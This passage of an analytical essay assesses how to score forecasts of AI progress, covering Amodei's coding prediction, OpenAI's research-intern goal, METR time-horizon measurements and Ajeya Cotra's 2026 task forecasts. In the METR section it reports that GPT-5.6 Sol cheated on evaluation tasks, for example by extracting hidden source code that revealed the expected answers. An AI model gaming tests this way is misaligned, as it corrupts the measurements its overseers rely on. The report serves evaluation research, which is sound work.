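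Amodei disagreed. In an October 2025 interview that Redwood Research quotes, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several of its customers. Asked whether AI wrote 90% of all Anthropic's code, he said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Articles repeated the first answer. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the 90% had "happened, at least at some places", including Anthropic (Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*). This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's later figure of "over 80%" for merged code. That figure could mean 92%, but Anthropic would probably have said so if it had passed 90%.

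In that interview Amodei also dated his forecast to "eight or nine months ago", when it was at least ten months old. A six-month window counted from this later date would have closed near the end of 2025. This kind of drift is a good reason to score forecasts from the first record, in this case the transcript of the original event.

His complaint that critics misread his prediction is fair, though. He told Patel that people had heard a prediction that companies would need 90% fewer programmers, and that AI writing 90% of lines of code was "a very weak criterion" by comparison. The March 2025 transcript supports him. He said then that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions, and only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code after twelve months. Greenblatt agrees that people often misquote him.

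Greenblatt's deeper objection is that AI's share of lines of code can rise much faster than useful output, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's staff reported working only 20 to 40% faster at a time when AI probably wrote most of the code they committed.

Greenblatt also tried to score the miss. He suggests that if "three to six months" means a median of 4.5 months, Amodei gave about a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of a miss. Greenblatt guessed that he himself would have won "a little over 1 bit", a likelihood ratio slightly above 2 to 1, which is what someone who gave a miss a 75% chance would have earned. But he hadn't published a distribution beforehand, so he was grading himself, as Amodei was when he called his own forecast "absolutely true". Greenblatt's verdict that the forecast missed is more credible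 than his score, because his reasoning is public and he read the forecast generously.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

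The definition of an intern had changed over time. In October 2025, the interns had to "meaningfully accelerate" researchers, but neither Pachocki nor Altman said by how much. In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that take a person a few days. By September, the definition still covered tasks of that length, but "under human direction" had replaced "autonomous".

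That change matters because, according to OpenAI's announcement, people had intervened at least once over the previous six months in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. An autonomous intern would presumably need less help than that with a single day's work. Under the September definition, the interventions don't count against the goal.

OpenAI also reported that in mid-August the median member of its research organisation used over $600 of AI computing a day at list prices, and that AI agents together worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. These figures measure how much researchers use the agents, not how much research they get out of them. The number of experiments per researcher had reached a record, but this may partly reflect growth in OpenAI's computing power.

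The success rates are more directly related to the goal. They generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If difficult tasks have uncertain outcomes more often than easy ones, the published rates are too high.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for setting the goal, defining it, taking the measurements and awarding the grade. The criticism is accurate, but it doesn't show that the grade is wrong. Human interns need supervision too. In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern. Brown also has a stake in the result, but comparing the model with human interns is a more natural test of the word "intern"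 than measuring total spending on agents. OpenAI may well have met its goal on a reasonable reading, but nobody had written down what result would have counted as missing it.

OpenAI can still avoid this with its next deadline. In October 2025 Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The September 2026 post keeps the date but describes a researcher that works "under human supervision". The company could publish a test now, such as: "An outside evaluator will pick 50 projects from our backlog that would each take a skilled researcher a month. We will have met the goal if the system completes 40 of them by 31 March 2028 without human help."

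### A target is partly a plan

Companies can object that their deadlines shouldn't be scored like Metaculus forecasts. Pachocki presented OpenAI's dates as internal goals that the company organises its work around, and said it "absolutely may be quite wrong" about them. Altman wrote on X, "We may totally fail at this goal" (quoted in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). A manager can reasonably set a date that the team has a 40% chance of meeting, because an ambitious date may get the work done sooner.

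A company also influences whether it meets its own deadline, because it can move researchers and computing power towards a goal or slow down for safety. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in summer 2026, after a security incident involving its agents. If a longer pause had delayed the intern until 2027, the missed deadline would have been weak evidence of how well OpenAI understood the technology.

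This is a good defence of a missed target, but it works less well for Anthropic, which presented its dates as a forecast, not a goal, and used them to urge the government to prepare. A company that wants to set a target and make a forecast could publish the target with a probability of meeting it: "We aim for September 2026 and think we have a 60% chance of meeting it, assuming we don't pause for safety reasons."

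A company that announces a date also risks being wrong, which it could avoid by saying nothing. As far as Greenblatt knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official forecast for general AI, and he gave it credit for that. He worried that his criticism might teach chief executives to keep quiet, and promised to praise those who make meaningful short-term predictions. OpenAI likewise published the intervention figure that its critics now use, which outsiders couldn't have found for themselves.

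### The first window, in late 2026

It is now late 2026, the date Anthropic gave in its March 2025 forecast, and its leaders are still making statements about how close powerful AI is. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the regular gains from adding computing power, hold for "only a year or two longer". That points to a window from mid-2027 to mid-2028, which opens at about the time the March 2025 window closes on Greenblatt's reading. The June forecast is separate and conditional, and its eventual score shouldn't replace the score for the earlier one.

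In October, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The filing mentions that Anthropic's models now contribute to the company's own research, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says AI is not yet capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems produce their own successors. If so, AI had not yet met Greenblatt's minimum of running AI research without people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing and concluded that reaching this point is Anthropic's core business plan (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Investors therefore have a direct interest in whether Anthropic says it is on schedule.

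The same month, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank that "the singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He meant that AI had begun to speed up scientific discovery. His statement can't resolve the forecast either way, because people use "singularity" for anything from faster research to a complete break with human history.

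In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A newsletter report is weak evidence for such a claim, but if the proof holds up, it would clearly satisfy the mathematical part of Anthropic's definition. The definition also covers most other disciplines, and a proof with a human co-author doesn't show that AI can run a research programme alone. A week earlier, Mowshowitz had written in *AI #195* that AI systems capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but that they also might not.

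## Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR takes its time horizon measurements itself and publishes them in hours, so forecasts of them don't depend on a company's own evidence. Forecasters registered numbers for the end of 2026, but by May AI systems were reaching the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

### From tasks to hours

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a human completion time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

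p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the AI system's chance of completing it, and METR chooses the h and β that fit best. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The chance is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). When β is large, success falls off quickly as tasks get longer, so the two horizons are close together.

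The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI system works. When AI systems complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows the code.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

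### The numbers on record

Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 in Planned Obsolescence on 14 January. The record 50% horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. She forecast what the longest 50% horizon "reported as of Dec 31, 2026" would be.

The other forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveyed its panel about the 80% horizon between 20 April and 11 May, when the record was 1.5 hours.

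| Forecaster | Horizon | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 50% | Median 24 hours; 20th percentile 15 hours; 80th percentile too long for METR to bound accurately |
| Experts | 80% | Median 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 80% | Median 3.5 hours |
| General public | 80% | Median 3 hours |

Cotra added that her 80th percentile was probably around 40 hours "in reality". She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately and was working on them.

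### Readings near the ceiling

| System | Published | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | June 2026 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
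| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | June 2026 | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated, just after METR had enlarged it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks an AI system can do and tasks it can't, because the failures put an upper bound on its ability. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest problems in the suite.

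Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. The formula shows that five tasks are too few to settle Cotra's forecast. If we treat Mythos Preview's horizons as exactly 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, β is about 0.84. A system with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 42% of 24-hour tasks, one with a 24-hour horizon 50%, and one with a 40-hour horizon 61%. On five such tasks, they would average 2.1, 2.5 and 3.0 successes. Repeating the attempts is of limited help, since systems often succeed every time or fail every time on a given task.

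METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts leaves no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of its three figures for the model robust, and it believed from other evidence that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

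### Judging the 24 hours

If we judged Cotra's forecast on the readings up to June, the record time horizon would be Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours", because GPT-5.6 Sol scores lower under METR's standard method.

That record is above her 20th percentile of 15 hours, but it is only weak evidence that progress is fast, because the interval for Mythos Preview goes down to 8.5 hours. Her median of 24 hours is inside the interval and above the limit of reliable measurement, so we can't tell from the readings whether it was too high or too low.

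Her 80th percentile is harder to score because she described it in two ways, as "too long for METR to bound accurately" and as 40 hours. Under the first description, the outcome had arguably reached her top 20% by May, even if the true horizon was only 17 hours. Under the second, nobody knows whether it had. The log penalty is 1.61 for an event she gave 20%, compared with 0.22 for a record above 15 hours, which she gave 80%. The first description is also partly a forecast of how quickly METR would write new tasks, which has little to do with how capable AI systems are.

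In early March, while working at METR, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecast of 24 hours already seemed much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) repeated that the January forecast had looked clearly too conservative by early March.

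She is probably right. At the old doubling time of seven months, a time horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 32 hours in ten more months. But the 12-hour estimate is uncertain, and the same calculation from the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, gives only 14 hours. She therefore also relies on other evidence, such as AI agents writing a web browser or a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. That evidence is a good reason for her to change her mind, but it doesn't resolve the question she asked in January.

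To see how much a better instrument would have helped, we can compare her January forecast with one centred on 100 hours. We assume that both are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with the spread implied by her figures of 15, 24 and 40 hours.

| What METR can establish | Chance under the 24-hour view | Chance under the 100-hour view | Favours the 100-hour view by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon is above 16 hours | 76% | 99.9% | 1.3 to 1 |
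| The horizon is above 40 hours | 19% | 94% | 4.9 to 1 |

An exact reading of 100 hours would favour the longer view by about 20 to 1, and an exact reading of 24 hours would favour the shorter view by the same ratio. With a ceiling at 16 hours, even a system far beyond 100 hours would give a ratio of only 1.3. This is right-censoring again, in hours of work instead of calendar dates. Unlike in the Metaculus case, waiting longer doesn't help, because only harder tasks can raise the ceiling.

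### The 80% forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel chose to forecast the 80% time horizon, which METR could still measure. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, and METR's suite has many more tasks around that length than at longer ones. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, but 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

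METR published that reading three days before the survey closed, so some panellists could have seen it before answering. AI Digest's survey had the same problem with o3.

At the old doubling time, a record of 3.1 hours in May would grow to about 6.7 hours by the end of December, roughly twice the experts' median. Asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The same trend would reach eight hours in early 2027, so even the superforecasters either expected a marked slowdown or hadn't used the trend.

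An 80% time horizon of eight hours may also be hard to measure. If the fitted curve had the same slope as Mythos Preview's, the 50% horizon would be about 41 hours, and METR needs data on long tasks to fit the curve. The 80% horizons on the paths of *AI 2027* are much harder still to measure.

### Which version counts?

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old code penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too flat. A strong system completes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest tasks, and flattening the curve moves that point further out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. A system that the old code put at 24 hours could come out as low as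 about 19 hours.

Other reasonable choices of analysis matter even more near the ceiling. Opus 4.6's time horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the publicly available tasks. Fitting alternative curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If Mythos Preview's 80% horizon rose by 100%, it would be about six hours, well above every median in the panel.

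In one test, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. Although this improved the model's record, it lowered the 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to be as flat to account for occasional failures on easy tasks.

Forecasts should be scored against METR's corrected method rather than the version forecasters had at the time. The old version may seem fairer, since Cotra was extending a series that ended at 4 hours 49 minutes, a figure the old code produced. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so someone could run the old calculation on new systems. But the resulting score would partly measure how well she predicted the effect of a mistake, which isn't useful to know, and the old method would give a misleading picture of what AI can do.

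When METR corrects its figures, the better default is to score forecasts against the newest version available on the closing date and report the old figure next to it. Cotra's wording supports this, since she forecast the longest horizon reported by 31 December. To guard against revisions, a forecaster can predict a ratio, such as "five times the horizon of Opus 4.5, with both calculated by the same method". That would cancel an error that affects both systems by the same proportion, but it would only partly cancel this one, because the old penalty inflated the horizons of strong systems more.

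A new set of tasks changes the measure more than a corrected formula does. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) appeared 15 days after Cotra's forecast and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems, and the new values generally lay within the old intervals. A scorer can therefore reasonably treat the new suite as a continuation of the old one.

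### The November tasks

It is less clear whether METR's latest tasks continue the series. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks. One was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another was to assess a set of conceptual arguments. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a wider update of METR's measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

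Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. AI systems continued to improve exponentially in some abilities but were weaker at work that needed judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

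Judging Cotra's forecast requires longer tasks. But a 24-hour horizon on a mixture of coding and judgement would be a greater achievement than one on coding alone. If METR pooled the two kinds of task, her median could look too high even though she had underestimated progress on the kind of task she had in mind. She knew that new tasks would change the mixture, and wrote that she wasn't "thinking too hard about that now".

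The lengths of very long tasks are also less certain, because METR can't easily pay people to spend weeks on each one. In METR's analysis of the older suite, 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task labelled 24 hours could therefore take 6 hours or 96.

### Naming a version, a bound or a substitute

Forecasters could have prevented some of this by naming the version they meant ("Time Horizon 1.1, with the code of 3 March 2026"), which settles arguments about corrections. That wouldn't have helped Cotra much, because that suite can't reliably measure a time horizon of 24 hours. Naming the version works best for a forecast well below the suite's upper limit, like the panel's.

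Forecasters can also predict a lower bound, for example by giving a probability that METR will publish a 50% horizon whose whole 95% interval is above eight hours. Mythos Preview would have resolved this as "yes" in May, despite METR's uncertainty about the upper end. But the bound depends on the task suite as well as the AI system, so adding tasks narrows the interval and can raise its lower end without any progress in AI. A low bound also doesn't distinguish a forecaster who expects 24 hours from one who expects 100.

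The third remedy is a fallback measure with its own forecast. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and can incorporate new ones, could have served as Cotra's fallback, since she gave a median forecast of 169 for it in the same post. But she didn't say it should replace the horizon forecast if METR's tasks ran out, so it is a separate prediction.

The substitute has to be fixed early because the choice can reverse the verdict on a forecast. In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through those two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours. Someone who adopted OpenAI's tasks as the substitute could claim that Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was about ten times too *high*.

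A usable rule could have combined the remedies: "We will use the highest 50% horizon METR publishes by 31 December 2026 on its current software suite, with cheating counted as failure. If METR calls the value unreliable, we will record the result as 'above METR's stated limit' and score the probability assigned to that. If METR publishes no horizon, we will score the Capabilities Index forecast instead." Under that rule, the May reading would count as "above 16 hours". Cotra's percentiles imply about a 76% chance of that, which gives a log penalty of 0.28.

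## Ajeya Cotra's ten task forecasts for 2026

The January post on Planned Obsolescence that contained Cotra's 24-hour horizon forecast also listed ten tasks, two in each of five fields, that anyone could check without METR's measurements. In each field, she estimated about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do the easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for the harder one. She therefore expected to be right about roughly four of the five easier tasks and four of the five harder ones.

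| Field | About 80% | About 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play *Pokémon*, or a similarly hard video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win *Slay the Spire 2*, a strategy card game, about as often as a top player |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organise a typical wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Make a 4-minute video with two characters and a somewhat coherent plot | Make a film of over 10 minutes that Cotra can't easily tell from a festival film |
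| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game) as good as the worst ones that sell | Make a ten-hour text adventure or a visual novel that Cotra thinks matches or beats a named game |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference could publish |

The game-playing systems could not have special training for the game and could use only a generic harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The video and game-design tasks had to start from a one-paragraph prompt. Cotra didn't set an exact budget, but in doubtful cases the AI could spend as much on computing as a person would charge for the same job. If a task was too expensive to test, she would rely on friends who understand AI well.

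### The scoring of 13 August

Cotra scored all ten on Planned Obsolescence on 13 August, and doesn't seem to have published a later scoring.

AI had clearly completed the *Pokémon* task. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 finished one *Pokémon* game after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable, a newer Anthropic model, finished another in about 50 hours, which Cotra considered close to what a ten-year-old would need. She thinks comparing computation is fairer than comparing hours, because she cares about how efficiently a system learns a new game. She estimated that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token (a short piece of text). At those rates, a child playing for 50 hours uses as much computation as a model does for about 450 million tokens.

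AI agents still could not match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*. In one project, they won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with a harness apparently built for the game. In January the standard was "a top player", but Cotra's August post changed it to a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours". Agents met neither standard. If they meet only the 50-hour standard in December, the task will count as done under the August version but not under the January one, and the January version should be used.

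Cotra judged the wedding "very clearly far from" done, arguing that companies have every reason to sell such a service and that she would have heard about the first wedding planned entirely by AI. That argument is weaker for a birthday party, which a family could hand over to an AI agent without anyone writing about it. She called the party unclear. Perhaps an agent could do it, but only with more setup and computing than anyone wants to pay for. Her January budget rule covers part of this, since the computing should cost no more than a human planner.

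AI had come close to making the 4-minute video but had not yet done it. Companies advertise products that seem to do it, but the best examples Cotra could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. AI had not yet made the festival film either, though she wouldn't be very surprised to see it by the end of the year. She thought AI could probably make the two-hour visual novel, since Steam, an online game shop, sells several that their makers say AI made almost entirely. She suspected that people had given the AI more than one paragraph of guidance for those games, but expected that AI with a good harness could meet her strict criteria. AI had clearly not yet made the better game.

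In mathematics, Cotra called the Olympiad task "decisively achieved" and the paper-writing task ambiguous. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and formal proof checkers had verified the results. But several people told her that agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. She replied that she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so the task had been "beaten in spirit".

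Read literally, the forecast counts against her here, because the task was to write a publishable paper, and in a footnote she doubts that AI writing will be good enough even by December. AI performance in mathematics was also uneven. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported that the best AI model scored 6 out of 10 on unseen problems in June, below the level of top mathematicians. A system can still write one publishable paper without solving every problem that experts can.

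### Perfect scores in Shanghai

The 2026 Olympiad ran from 10 to 20 July, with 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants got full marks. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, which carries an AFP report, says two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, claimed full marks for their AI models. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had graded its solutions.

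Some coverage presented these claims as established. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the 42 out of 42 for Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) without saying that the company was the source. The company calls the result "officially certified", but the organisers don't appear to have published any AI scores. In *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator*, a marker at the 2025 contest described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking markers to evaluate proofs on the spot, whereas normal marking uses confidential marking schemes and discussion among several markers.

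Unofficial marks are even less reliable. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four AI models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and said that all of them scored 42. Cline, a company that makes AI coding tools, ran the same test and reported in *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* that Kimi K3 scored 35, with full marks on problem 3 but only 3 out of 7 on problem 6. The median human score was zero on both problems, so either could count as the hardest. If Kimi K3's 35 had been the best result, Cotra would have had to choose between them without a written rule, though Christiano had written one for his bet.

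A perfect score makes the choice unnecessary. Her forecast also didn't require official marking, a time limit or a released model. The last omission matters because Xiaohongshu used an internal harness that generated proofs repeatedly and used tools to check and improve them. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, points out that the model the company released in August is not the system that took the test. Several separate claims of full marks make it very probable that the forecast came true, but marks published by the organisers would be much better evidence than the companies' announcements.

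### Ahead of schedule in August?

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones "somewhat (30%-50%) faster" than she had predicted. She judged mathematics to be well ahead, games and game design a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track.

A count taken before the window closes is biased towards finding that AI is moving faster than forecast, because a success can be known early and a failure only at the end. Suppose an easier task has the same chance of being done each day until it is done, with a total chance of 80% by 31 December. Its median date is then 14 June, 151 days after Cotra published her forecasts. But such tasks finished by 13 August would have taken only 89 days on average, because the slower ones aren't finished yet. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would think that AI was moving 70% faster than forecast, even though every forecast was exactly right.

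Early successes on the harder tasks can be even more misleading. If a task has a 20% chance of being done by the end of 2026, and the rate stays constant, its median completion date is in early 2029, so any success in 2026 looks more than two years early. But each of these five tasks had about a 13% chance of being done by 13 August. If they were independent, there was a 49% chance that at least one would be done by then and look years early.

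Cotra also looked at the unfinished tasks, so she avoided the worst of this problem. But she decided to rescore the list after a burst of news about AI proving theorems. If people score their forecasts when there is good news, the interim scores will be too favourable to fast progress, even if they judge every task fairly. She could have avoided this bias by announcing in January that she would score the list on, say, 30 June and 30 September.

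A fairer test is to compare the August count with the number of successes her forecasts implied by that date. The table does this for a constant daily chance of success and for one that rises steadily from zero, which fits gradual progress better. It counts the Olympiad at its full 80% because the contest was due to be over by August. The strict count includes only *Pokémon* and the Olympiad, while the generous count adds the visual novel, the birthday party and the mathematics paper.

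| By 13 August | Easier five | Harder five |
|---|---|---|
| Expected, constant chance | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Expected, rising chance | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Strict count | 2 | 0 |
| Generous count | 4 | 1 |

Both expectations lie between the two counts, so the tally gives little reason to think that AI was ahead of schedule, though it can't rule that out. If everything were happening 40% faster, the constant-chance expectation for the easier tasks would rise from 3.3 to 3.9, which is less than the gap between the strict and generous counts.

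Cotra's claim about mathematics is also less secure than it looks. The Olympiad takes place in July, so AI couldn't have solved its hardest problem early. Her view that mathematics was well ahead therefore depends on the paper, the one harder task whose result she called ambiguous. She may still be right, because she knew how close the unfinished tasks were, and a tally doesn't include that. But she gave probabilities for only a single date, and nobody can work out a speed from those without assuming how the chance was spread over the year.

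### What five results can show

The full count will be available on 31 December, but five forecasts at 80% are a small sample. If the tasks are independent and each really has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The table compares this with two other cases, one in which Cotra was overconfident and one in which she was underconfident.

| Easier tasks done | If the true chance is 60% | 80% | 95% |
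|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 7.8% | 33% | 77% |
| Four | 26% | 41% | 20% |
| Three | 35% | 20% | 2.1% |
| Two or fewer | 32% | 5.8% | 0.1% |

If AI does all five of the easier tasks, the result favours a true chance of 95% per task over Cotra's 80% by only 2.4 to 1. That is weak evidence that she was too cautious, though people will probably say she was. Three successes favour 60% over 80% by 1.7 to 1, and two or fewer favour it by 5.5 to 1. The same ratios apply in reverse to the harder five, where her forecasts imply a 33% chance that none succeeds and a 5.8% chance that three or more do.

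The tasks aren't independent, however, because better general models help with all of them. If 2026 is equally likely to be a fast year, in which each easier task has a 95% chance, or a slow one, in which each has a 65% chance, then each task still has an 80% chance overall. But the probability of two or fewer successes doubles to 12%, and the probability of all five rises to 44%. An extreme result would then be stronger evidence about whether the year was fast or slow than about Cotra's calibration.

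Tasks within a field are more closely linked. An AI that can organise a wedding can almost certainly organise a birthday party, so that pair has three likely outcomes: both tasks (20%), only the party (60%) or neither (20%). Together, the two forecasts give a 60% interval for how good AI will be at logistics by December. This helps explain Cotra's complaint that she had set the two video tasks too close together. If most of the difficulty of making a festival film is in making a coherent four-minute scene, few systems will be able to make the scene but not the film, so 60% is too high a probability for that outcome.

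### A judge with a stake

Cotra wrote the forecasts and judged them with, she says, a lot of help from Fable and OpenAI's model Sol. In January she had named her friends as the fallback judges. Fable's answer on the party was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it. Sol's answer was more sceptical, and Cotra leaned towards it. Fable's first answer on the four-minute video was that AI had made it. Models can search for examples quickly, but they are poor independent judges of what AI can do, and two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

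Judging her own forecasts leniently improves Cotra's score on the easier tasks but worsens it on the harder ones, which she gave only a 20% chance. If she counts the mathematics paper as done, her average Brier score on the harder five worsens from 0.04 to 0.16. Her verdict of "beaten in spirit" therefore went against her own interest, which makes it more credible, though not more faithful to the January wording.

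Other forecasters have faced the same choice. *2025 state of ai report and predictions* describes a team that scored its own predictions 5 out of 10, though one reader thought it could have claimed 7 or 8. That much discretion in judging can make a mediocre record look good.

Some of Cotra's criteria are matters of taste, such as whether a game is "decidedly better" than one she likes. This is a minor problem if everyone knows whose taste counts, but she should judge the works without knowing which are by AI. For the film task, someone could show her ten pairs, each with one festival film and one AI film, and ask her to pick the AI film in each. If she were guessing, she would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time, so the task could count as done if she gets seven or fewer right.

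### From ten tasks to automated research

In the same January post, Cotra gave a 10% probability to near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026. She defined this to mean that the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She gave 5% to an AI that outperforms the leading human expert in every field, 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply without people, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI.

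In August she wrote that although the tasks had come somewhat early, she didn't necessarily think she should "mechanically increase" these odds. One reason was that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and AI is disproportionately good at such tasks. The results fit this explanation. The two clear successes have obvious end points, a finished game and a correct proof, while organising a wedding requires reliability and judgement over many months. Running a research programme is probably more like organising a wedding.

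She also said that people she respects told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. If they meant the extreme milestones, her 10% may have been too high, and strong results would only bring the right figure closer to 10%. But if they meant the ten tasks, beating a forecast that already seemed too bullish would be a reason to raise the 10%.

The time already elapsed is another reason not to raise the 10%. By 13 August, 60% of the window was gone and AI hadn't automated AI research. If the monthly chance was constant, about 4% remained for the rest of the year, and if it was rising, about 6.5% remained. To get back to 10%, the task results would have to be 2.6 times as likely in a world where automation arrives by December as in one where it doesn't, or 1.6 times as likely if the monthly chance was rising. A forecaster who still said 10% in August would therefore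 already have become more optimistic about the speed of AI progress since January.

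## How much a set of misses can show

The eight cases differ in almost everything that determines how much a miss can teach.

| Case | Window | Form of forecast | Scoring rule | Judge | Fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH and MMLU | To 30 June of each year, 2022 to 2025 | Full distribution | Proper rule, paid in money | Steinhardt, who commissioned the questions | Dates and sources, but not whether tools counted |
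| Olympiad gold | Contests from 2022 to 2025 | One probability | Log score, in bits | The two bettors | The rule for the hardest problem, but not an agreed deadline |
| General AI on Metaculus | 2020 to 2200 | Distribution over dates | Log score, averaged over time | Question author and two experts, if people disagree | The four tests, but no earlier closing date |
| AI Digest survey | To 31 December 2025 | Medians, probabilities, optional intervals | Leaderboard formula | Lifland, who helped run the survey | Questions and sources, but few rules for changed tests |
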